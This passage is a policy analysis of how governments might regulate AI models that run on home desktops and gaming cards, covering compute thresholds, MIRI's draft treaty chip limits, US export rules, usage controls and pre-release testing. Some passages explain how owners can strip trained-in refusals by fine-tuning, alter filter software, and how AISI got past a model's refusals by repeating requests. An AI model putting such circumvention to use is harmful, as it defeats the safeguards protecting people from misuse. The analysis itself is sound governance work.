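The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker calls the thresholds short-sighted, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One of the examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B overtook within a year. From the published token counts, the smaller model took about a fifth of the training compute:

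*Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴*

*Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³*

Developers can reach strong performance below a compute threshold through methods such as better data, longer training of small models, distillation and more reasoning at the time of use. Hooker prefers thresholds that are updated as the technology changes, and a measure of risk that combines compute with other evidence.

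CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that a rule based on training compute departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on one way of building a product. It also argues that training compute may soon become a poor proxy for risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect measure but defend it for a narrower purpose, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then determine which precautions a model needs. The Institute for Law and AI takes much the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

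*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre co-written by Heim, lists considerable practical advantages of these thresholds. A company has to reserve its chips before training starts, so it can estimate the total compute in advance, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can check the estimate against a cloud company's records. Because computation costs money, the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them. The study adds that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability since developers began to rely on synthetic data and on longer reasoning when a model is in use.

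The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker's examples show that training compute is a poor way to rank models by risk, but Heim and Koessler propose using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not to rank them. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Models that fit on a gaming card trail the best ones by roughly 6 to 12 months, so this filter will leave nearly all of them unexamined even if it works as intended.

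A compute threshold may still help indirectly. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a frontier model, which the rules cover, so regulators could learn of it several months before it appears in a model that can run on a gaming graphics card. That time is useful for repairing software or tightening controls on materials, but it gives regulators no control over the smaller model.

#### Lowering the threshold

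A government could try to cover models small enough to run on personal devices by lowering the compute threshold. A threshold of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover Qwen3-32B and GLM-5. It would also cover a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 2024, which was trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That model scored only 10 on the Artificial Analysis index and would add nothing to today's dangers.

Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B roughly matched OpenAI's o3 on a broad index and activates about 3 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on as much text as Qwen3, training took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Training a dense phone model with 3 billion parameters on the same amount of text would take about as many. No threshold on training compute can separate the two, so a government that wanted to examine the first would also have to examine the second,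 along with many chatbots, translation models and student projects. Puri's comparison of campaigns with ordinary work found a similar overlap in the computation used to run models.

The revoked executive order lowered the threshold only for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A narrow rule like this catches fewer harmless models than lowering the threshold for all models would. But it works only where regulators can recognize the danger from the training data, and a general chatbot that can write exploits learned much of that skill from ordinary code.

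#### Raising it, or looking below it

Most of the political pressure in Europe, however, has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models looked likely to pass 10²⁵ within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Raising it to 10²⁶ would spare companies that make ordinary large models and leave every model in the table above outside the presumption.

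The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. California and New York have no such power. The Commission's criteria include the number of parameters, so a model's size in memory can count towards designation even though it is not part of the threshold.

Designation may not help much with device-sized models, because it requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that standard to rise as the best models improve. A model that runs on a gaming card can be dangerous without being that capable, so the Commission would have to rely on the model's impact, such as its number of users. That is hard to measure for a model that runs without a provider.

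In a finding in AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of training operations meets all three criteria fairly well. A test of what a finished model can do would fail the first, but it could distinguish Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from a phone model, which a count of training operations could not.

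## Thresholds on hardware: a draft treaty and the export rules

If a government can't identify dangerous models by counting training operations, it could count machines instead. A research institute has drafted a treaty that would do this, but no government has adopted it. US export controls on AI chips already do something similar.

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects that an AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025, it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building such an AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a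 treaty doesn't exist yet.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10²². Further training of models that already exist would be limited to 10²³ operations. All three figures are far below the main thresholds in European and American law. Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 each took more than 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train such models from scratch again. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, at an estimated 6.5 × 10²³, would need approval, as would a phone model with 3 billion parameters once its training text passed about 560 billion tokens:

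*10²² ÷ (6 × 3 billion) ≈ 560 billion tokens*

A limit on hardware backs up the limits on training. Anyone who owned AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a facility known to the technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these clusters, and would update a register of their locations and serial numbers every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them remotely. Smaller sets could stay where they are without monitoring, as long as nobody networked them into a larger cluster, moved them around to avoid inspectors or used them for banned training.

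### Why the draft spares household hardware

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because so few chips train slowly. They assume 8-bit precision and half the chips' peak speed:

*16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second*

*10²² operations: 7.3 days*

*10²⁴ operations: 2 years*

An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold in about a week, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

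Price was another reason. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory, and says one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs.

A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They think even a limit of 16 will be challenging to enforce, though they leave open lowering it to 8 later.

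They also think it would be morally wrong for governments to monitor consumer computers, and doubt that governments could. But they cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, household computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and possibly into consumer hardware that trains models efficiently. It would leave today's home computers alone but could slow the development of future ones.

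The draft doesn't try to stop people from running open-weight models that are already public; Scher and colleagues consider stopping them infeasible. The limit of 10²³ operations on further training is meant to prevent large modifications but would still allow small ones. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B, at roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations, would not require monitoring.

### Two desktops or three

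MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a second hardware limit in April in response to training spread over many small sites. A cluster now also needs monitoring if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

It could also cover desktop computers that the original limit would have missed. Apple gives no absolute arithmetic speed for the 512 GB M5 Ultra desktop, but the estimated speed at which it reads prompts with GLM-5 gives a rough idea:

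*2 × 40 billion parameters × 155.6 tokens per second × 4 ≈ 50 trillion operations per second*

Software rarely reaches a chip's full speed, so the rated figure may be two or three times higher. Even at 150 trillion operations per second, it would take more than 100 desktops to match the arithmetic speed of 16 H100s. Measured by memory, three are enough:

*512 GB ÷ 80 GB = 6.4 H100s per desktop*

*two desktops: 1,024 GB, below the limit*

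*three desktops: 1,536 GB, above the limit*

The table assumes that all of the desktop's memory counts. The models are the largest that fit with some memory left for the operating system.

| Desktops | Memory, in H100s | Monitored? | Largest open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | No | GLM-5.3 at 4 bits (467 GB) |
| 2 | 12.8 | No | DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits (862 GB) |
| 3 | 19.2 | Yes | Kimi K3 at 3 bits (at least 1.04 TB) |
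| 4 | 25.6 | Yes | Kimi K3 at its original precision (1.56 TB) |

Two desktops could also hold Kimi K3 at about 1 bit per parameter, but compression that severe would probably do a lot of damage.

The limit separates these models by size much better than by ability. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3, but the two scored about the same on the Artificial Analysis index in August. GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working exploits, and it runs on a single desktop with 40 per cent of the permitted memory.

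Crossing the memory limit also costs much less than the half-million dollars Scher and colleagues had in mind. Three desktops together cost about $67,000 and draw around 600 watts, less than a single H100 does. A small company or a rich hobbyist could buy them without thinking of them as a data centre. Under the treaty, the owner of four desktops could keep Kimi K3 but would have to move the machines to a monitored facility.

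### Whether the desktop counts at all

Article II of the treaty defines AI chips as specialized circuits designed primarily for AI, but it also includes all graphics processors and neural processing units, the AI circuits built into many new phones and laptops. The M5 Ultra has both, so it probably counts, even though it also edits video and runs spreadsheets and so isn't well described as designed primarily for AI. The definition may also include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and that any set of chips able to train or run AI needs monitoring if it is above the limit.

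It is harder to say whether the Mac's memory counts, because Article II doesn't define "accelerator memory" or mention shared memory. In explaining the amendment, MIRI refers to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind used in data-centre chips. Neither Macs nor gaming cards have it, so if only that kind counts, no number of desktops would reach the memory limit.

If the limit instead covers whatever memory the graphics processor can use, the answer depends on whether the owner has raised the default macOS limit:

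*default: 3 × 384 GB = 1,152 GB, below the limit*

*raised: 3 × 472 GB = 1,416 GB, above the limit*

Counting all shared memory would lead to absurd results. An office with 81 ordinary laptops, each with 16 GB of memory and a neural processing unit, would need monitoring, because the treaty counts chips in the same place as a cluster even if nobody has connected them. One of its examples is three servers in the same building.

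The purpose of the limit also favours a narrow reading. At 50 trillion operations per second each, three desktops would need about two years to reach 10²² operations, compared with a week for 16 H100s. The desktops can run large models, which the treaty allows, but they are nearly useless for the training it is meant to prevent.

The definition of an AI chip matters even more for new machines. Under Article VI, the coalition would track every new AI chip until someone installed it in a declared cluster. Taken literally, that would end household sales of gaming cards and M5 Ultra desktops. Scher and colleagues probably don't intend this. Article V lets people keep small sets of chips, and according to the commentary on Article VI, inspectors would recognize AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory. The draft leaves the precise definition to an annex that negotiators would have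 to write.

### Gaming cards in other proposals

For gaming cards, the limit on arithmetic speed applies before the limit on memory. The treaty measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input:

*H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800*

*RTX 5090: 1,680 × 4 ≈ 6,700, or 0.42 H100s*

*16 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 38 cards*

Thirty-eight cards have 1,216 GB of memory in total, just under the limit. At the launch price they cost $76,000, less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. An internet café or a university computer room could have that many in one building.

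*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to argue against low limits. It calculates that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. To check how people use a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would also have to make sure nobody had secretly collected 100 gaming cards, which anyone can buy.

Baker and colleagues therefore consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They also exclude smaller activities because many inspection methods rely on random samples and estimates, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. This scope leaves out any danger from a few copies of a model, and they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at scale.

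Aarne and Petrie (2025) go further in *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, and suggest that governments could probably exempt consumer cards altogether. In their scheme, each data-centre chip would contain a small secure processor that could prove what the chip had been doing, or block certain uses. Consumer cards wouldn't need one, as long as governments kept any single buyer from stockpiling them and made them less useful in large clusters, for which a small tax on fast networking features might be enough.

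They expect intelligence agencies and inspectors to notice if a state or a large company used consumer cards on a large scale. They also think recalling the cards people already own would be impractical. Rules for new cards would then achieve little, because a criminal could use an old one.

Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could fine-tune and run models on consumer cards. They consider the threat small because the secure chips would protect the weights of powerful models, so criminals would be unlikely to get them. That reasoning holds for closed models, but anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.3. The exemption is therefore much safer if developers keep their strongest models closed.

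Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their review of enforcement methods, and leave open whether people could use them to break an agreement. They compare eight proposals, three of which set a limit on computing speed above which owners need monitoring or a licence. MIRI's is by far the lowest:

*MIRI: 16 H100s*

*Miotti and colleagues: 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s*

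*Aguirre: 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s*

Even the highest of these is below the size that satellites can reliably find, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10,000 H100s. A site that size uses 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Governments would have to rely mostly on sales records, informants and inspections to enforce a limit of 16.

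### What the export rules count

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips, chiefly to limit China's access to them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the current definition of a controlled chip, which has two parts, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips with high performance per unit of area.

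An RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, which is over the threshold. The M5 Ultra is probably under it, since 50 to 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 800 to 2,400. TPP doesn't measure how much memory a chip can use, so a desktop that can hold GLM-5.3 ranks well below a gaming card that can't.

Gaming cards above the control threshold face looser export rules than data-centre chips. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* contains an exception that lets companies ship controlled chips without a licence to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It excludes chips that meet 3A090.a and are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". Companies can therefore use the exception to send RTX 5090s to China, but they must first notify BIS, which can object. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*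 (2024) adds a second exception for shipments that need no notification, and rules out both exceptions for countries such as Russia and Iran.

So two chips with the same performance can face different rules because one is sold for games. MIRI's treaty bases its rules on chips' combined performance, whatever they were sold for.

BIS loosened its export rules for data-centre chips in January 2026 and tightened them in November. The January change allowed case-by-case review of exports to China of chips up to the level of NVIDIA's H200, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the November rule adds five countries to the roughly 40 for which licences were already required.

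The November rule also covers remote access. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or companies from certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. That is a lot of hardware:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s*

*12,000,000 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 1,800 RTX 5090s*

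Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the exceptions that the rule removed. The exception for consumer cards isn't among them, so it still appears to be in force. The rule also dropped an export control on the weights of the most advanced models. That control came from a Biden-era regulation that the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce.

The export rules don't affect someone in the United States who buys a graphics card or a desktop and uses it at home. They apply when hardware crosses a border or changes hands abroad, and they don't limit how much hardware a domestic buyer can own.

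### Stopping a model before it exists

Both the treaty and the export rules target large installations. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why MIRI, where he works, concentrates on training. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few chips can run it. Governments can hope to find and watch the large clusters used for training, but watching every cluster that could run the model would be far harder.

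Deleting a dangerous model after training wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer couldn't prove that no copies were left. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up only about 1 TB. Training also produces many copies, since developers spread the model over many chips and save it repeatedly. The developer has the easiest access to these copies and might be hiding one.

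Barnett thinks that if the weights became public, people could very likely run the model on unmonitored clusters, and that stopping them could be effectively impossible. Governments would therefore have to act before anyone trained or released such a model. They might not know when to act, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early by tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and keeping chip production concentrated in a few places. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering these buyers towards cloud services. This is stricter than the draft treaty, which tolerates small private clusters.

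GLM-5 illustrates the difference between training and running, though it took fewer chips than Barnett's examples. At 16 bits and half of peak speed, its pre-training needed:

*6.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (989 trillion × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds*

*= about 1,800 H100s for 90 days, or 16 H100s for 27 years*

Running it takes one desktop. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s falls between the two, a long way from the first.

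### Replies to Barnett

Training may be harder to contain than this suggests. A site with 1,800 H100s has far fewer than the 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be reliable. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have no traceable owner. A determined government might hide enough of them to train a model like GLM-5.

The number of chips needed is also falling. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. Going from 1,800 H100s to 16 is a reduction of about 110 times:

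*at 3 times a year: about 4 years*

*at 60 times a year: about 14 months*

After that, a cluster too small for the treaty to cover could train a model as good as GLM-5 in three months. Barnett concedes that governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. His case therefore depends on restricting research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to inspect because researchers need no special building and a new training method can fit in a short document.

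Governments might also be able to allow a dangerous model to exist if its weights could be kept from spreading. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure chips could keep the weights encrypted so that only other approved chips could decrypt them, and that devices on the network could help confirm this. But the technology isn't ready to withstand a hostile state, and it can't contain weights that are already public.

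Aarne and Petrie question whether governments need to hold models below a fixed level of ability. Better methods help large developers as well as small ones, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use the lead to build defences. By the time a home computer can run a model that finds flaws in software, stronger models could have found and fixed many of them. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper than any defence. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. The disagreement is therefore partly about which danger one has in mind, and Aarne and Petrie's argument is stronger for software than for pathogens.

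The amount of computation needed to do harm matters too. Barnett allows that if a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons at great length, using it that way may require large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. The same applies to work that requires many copies of a model. Running a thousand copies of GLM-5.3 would take about 150 B300 chips, each faster than an H100, and so would far exceed MIRI's limit.

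This matters for the danger that Barnett stresses most, a model that speeds up AI research and so leads to more dangerous successors. Such research would probably need many copies working at once and chips for their experiments, so a limit on hardware could restrain it even after the weights had leaked. But an attack on one company may need only one copy, which can run on a desktop that treaty inspectors would have no reason to visit.

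## Rules on use and release: what still works when the model runs at home

Limits on training and hardware don't cover a single desktop. Governments could instead regulate how people use a model, or what a developer must do before publishing its weights. Providers already have most of the technology to enforce rules on use, but it works only on requests that pass through their servers.

### Twenty mechanisms, rated for readiness

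Ansari's taxonomy, dated September 2026, lists twenty mechanisms for governing a model in use. Six monitor what the model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring records are true, and seven enforce limits.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology | 15 | Account identity, output filters, rate limits |
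| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model wrote an answer |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Energy records for each request |

To be listed, a mechanism needed at least one academic source and some evidence from the providers' documentation. Where the sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The top rating means only that the technology is in commercial use, not that a regulator could trust the results. For example, reports of capability tests get the top rating, although no provider signs them in a way that outsiders can check.

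An engineer with no part in the project rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms without seeing Ansari's ratings. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the others, where the engineer was more cautious. Ansari measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the size of each difference:

*observed disagreement = 2 ÷ 7*

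*disagreement expected by chance = 54 ÷ 49*

*kappa = 1 − (2 ÷ 7) ÷ (54 ÷ 49) ≈ 0.74*

People usually call a weighted kappa at this level substantial agreement, but seven mechanisms are too few for a firm conclusion. The unweighted kappa is 0.53, and agreement on one more mechanism would have raised the weighted kappa to 0.87.

Ansari's separate assessment of how well the mechanisms hold up against different opponents matters more for home use, but nobody checked it. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads a model is its user, its operator and, if they retrain it, its developer. Ansari does not rate that combination because the assessment is based on a commercial provider.

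### Three mechanisms on a private computer

Monitoring users by account requires a login and a server that keeps a log, but a program that runs a model at home needs neither. A law could require such programs to keep a log, but the computer's owner could delete the log or switch to a program that doesn't keep one.

A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that signs a statement about the software it has run, can verify which model ran. NVIDIA supports this on its H100 and B200 data-centre chips, but none of the four providers yet offers such proof with a model's answers. Even if every home computer had the hardware, someone would have to ask for the proof. A bank could require it from a supplier, but a person planning a fraud has no customer who would ask for it. The proof also can't show whether the owner ran other models.

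Output filtering can enforce rules on use in three places. Developers train some refusals into the model's weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Other filters are in the software around the model, which the owner of a home computer can change. The filters that are hardest to avoid are on the provider's servers, where the provider can also suspend accounts, but someone running the model at home never contacts those servers.

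The closest thing to a rate limit at home is the speed of the machine. Some new Anthropic customers may send only 30,000 input tokens per minute. With GLM-5, an M5 Ultra desktop could read about 37,000:

*155.6 tokens per second × 4 × 60 ≈ 37,000 tokens per minute*

So the desktop's owner has roughly the capacity of a small paying customer but has no account. Ansari accepts that platform controls cannot reach such a machine and leaves it to hardware rules. But the main hardware proposals exempt single desktops, so neither kind of rule covers it.

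### Counting inference as well as training

A threshold on training misses any ability a model gains by reasoning for longer when in use. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, suggest adding the two kinds of computation on a logarithmic scale:

*score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)*

They call this imperfect and give no values for *a* and *b*. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) supplies a rough exchange rate, in which a thousandfold increase in inference is worth about a hundredfold increase in training. That makes *b* two thirds of *a*, and the score can be turned back into an equivalent amount of training:

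*equivalent training compute = training compute × (inference used ÷ ordinary inference)^(2/3)*

Take a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, trained with 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens and a long task takes 110,000.

*ordinary answer: 2 × 3 billion × 1,000 = 6 × 10¹² operations*

*long task: 2 × 3 billion × 110,000 = 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations*

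*equivalent training compute: 6.5 × 10²³ × 110^(2/3) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵*

The model's training compute is far below the European threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the current rule does not cover it. The adjusted formula would cover it, because it puts the model above the threshold on the long task.

Now suppose the model runs on an Android phone that streams experts from flash storage at 5 to 6 tokens per second. The long task takes five to six hours if the phone stays cool, but it uses the same number of operations and gives an answer of the same quality as on a server. A provider would record the 110,000 tokens, but nobody records them on the phone, so a regulator would know only the training figure. The formula also gives the same score to a dense phone model with 3 billion parameters and the same training compute, although the larger model is much more capable.

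*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold of this kind depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. To avoid this, it suggests one threshold of 10²⁶ operations for all models and a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Regulators could apply both before release, without monitoring users. The lower threshold would cover GLM-5 and Qwen3-32B but not the model in the example. Since most leading open-weight models now reason at length, it would in practice become the main threshold.

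Another proposal, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), would have cloud companies report customers whose inference exceeds the computation used to train the model by some margin. It admits that this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the cloud company has to learn what the computation is for. The rule would never affect a desktop. At about 50 trillion operations per second, matching GLM-5's training would take:

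*6.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 50 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 4,300 years*

Cost may restrain companies that use more inference to make up for less training. *Defending Compute Thresholds* notes that this makes every request more expensive, which adds up for a business with millions of users. The expense matters little to one person with a gaming card, who pays about 6 cents in electricity for a long task.

### Testing before the weights are public

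Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Publication is therefore the last chance to make a decision that applies to every copy. A rule that requires tests at that point applies regardless of the model's size or the device it will run on, so it could distinguish a dangerous 35-billion-parameter model from a harmless one with the same training compute.

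Z.ai came close to following such a rule voluntarily. It held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, Abdullahi reported at the time in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It published them after two weeks of evaluation with security partners it had vetted, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The published model can still write exploits from security fixes, as Epoch AI found with six Firefox releases.

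The evaluation gave the partners a short head start, but it didn't keep the ability from the public. A test can do that only if somebody decides beforehand which results would stop or delay publication.

The tests also have to measure what an owner could get the model to do, even if it refuses at first. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Other people will make that effort in the years after release. A cautious regulator would therefore set the limit some way below the level it considers dangerous.

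The biggest difficulty is that a single developer who publishes without testing can defeat the rule for everyone. Only a few companies can train a model like GLM-5.3, so supervising them is much easier than supervising millions of computer owners. But several of the leading ones are Chinese, and a rule that binds only American and European companies would miss them. Even the American government has concentrated on closed models, whose developers can still correct a mistake after release. Its voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

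### Hosting sites and device makers

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites. A law could require these sites to ask for a test report before they list a highly capable model, to check the identity of people who download the riskiest files, and to take down copies with their safeguards removed.

Cloud companies already do some of this. According to Ansari, Google requires customers to accept extra terms before using certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's. It also scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models on its platform for child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own checks. An intermediary can therefore add controls that the developer did not. Google can keep applying them because the model stays on its servers, whereas a download site loses control of the file once the download finishes.

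*GLM-5.3 at 4 bits: 467 GB at 100 megabits per second ≈ 10 hours*

*Bonsai 27B at 1 bit: 3.9 GB at 100 megabits per second ≈ 5 minutes*

Once someone has downloaded a model, they can copy the file to a drive or upload it somewhere else. Blocking known files would not help much, because compressing a model again at a slightly different precision produces a file that no longer matches the blocked one. Duties on hosting sites would work best on the day of release. If the main sites refused to list an untested model, even a foreign developer would face some pressure, although it could still publish the weights on its own website.

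Device makers have less control over which models people run, except on phones. Apple decides how much memory an iPhone app may use and reviews the apps in its store, so it could reject those that run particular models. On a Mac, the owner can install almost any program and raise the graphics processor's memory limit with one command. To block a model on a Mac, the operating system would have to inspect private files and recognize altered copies of the model. If shops reported customers who buy several 512 GB desktops, they would still miss those who buy only one, which is enough to run GLM-5.3.

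### How many months there are to prepare

If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, the frontier lag gives an estimate of how long defenders have before the same ability reaches private machines. They gain time if they get access before the closed model's release, and lose time if nobody notices the danger at once:

*time to prepare = frontier lag + early access − time to recognize the danger*

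The last column of the table assumes no early access and two months to recognize the danger.

| Where the ability arrives | Frontier lag | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop with 512 GB | 4–7 months, from tests of hacking | 2–5 months |
| One gaming card | 6–12 months, from general tests | 4–10 months |

The figure for the card is less certain because nobody has measured its lag on hacking. That lag can't be shorter than the lag for open-weight models in general.

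In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the same lags hold, a model of similar ability would run on a desktop between August and November 2026, and on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates are extrapolations, and the real lags could be longer. AISI warns that its earlier results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

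In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues that governments should build their policy around it. She distinguishes between limiting the most advanced models and limiting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can keep tracking the few companies that build them. But a fixed ability gets cheaper every year, so governments would have to watch more and more people to keep it from spreading. Toner compares this to a world where bombs needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

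Toner would use the time to help power companies and other essential services improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to stockpile protective equipment. Delaying the release of open-weight models or predicting dangerous abilities earlier would provide more time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that governments should pay more attention to adaptation to complement restrictions on AI systems.

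Firefox shows how much defenders can do with early access to a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

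Firefox updates itself, but a lot of software doesn't. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn argues that frontier models can find and repair flaws quickly enough, and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits on its own from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it used 21 fixes to the core of Windows to build 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. GLM-5.3 can now do some of this work on home hardware. For an organization that installs updates late, the number of days between a fix and an attack is what matters. Several months of warning won't help it unless it learns to update faster.

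Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI makes a similar objection in The Next Web's article. Papadatos thinks developers should not publish dangerous abilities at all, because a hospital can't adapt in the week it takes a ransomware gang to change its tactics. Toner also doubts that the buffer will always be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and several threats might arrive within a few years. Toner still prefers this strategy to restricting access indefinitely, which would be intrusive and probably fail.

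### What restrictions would cost

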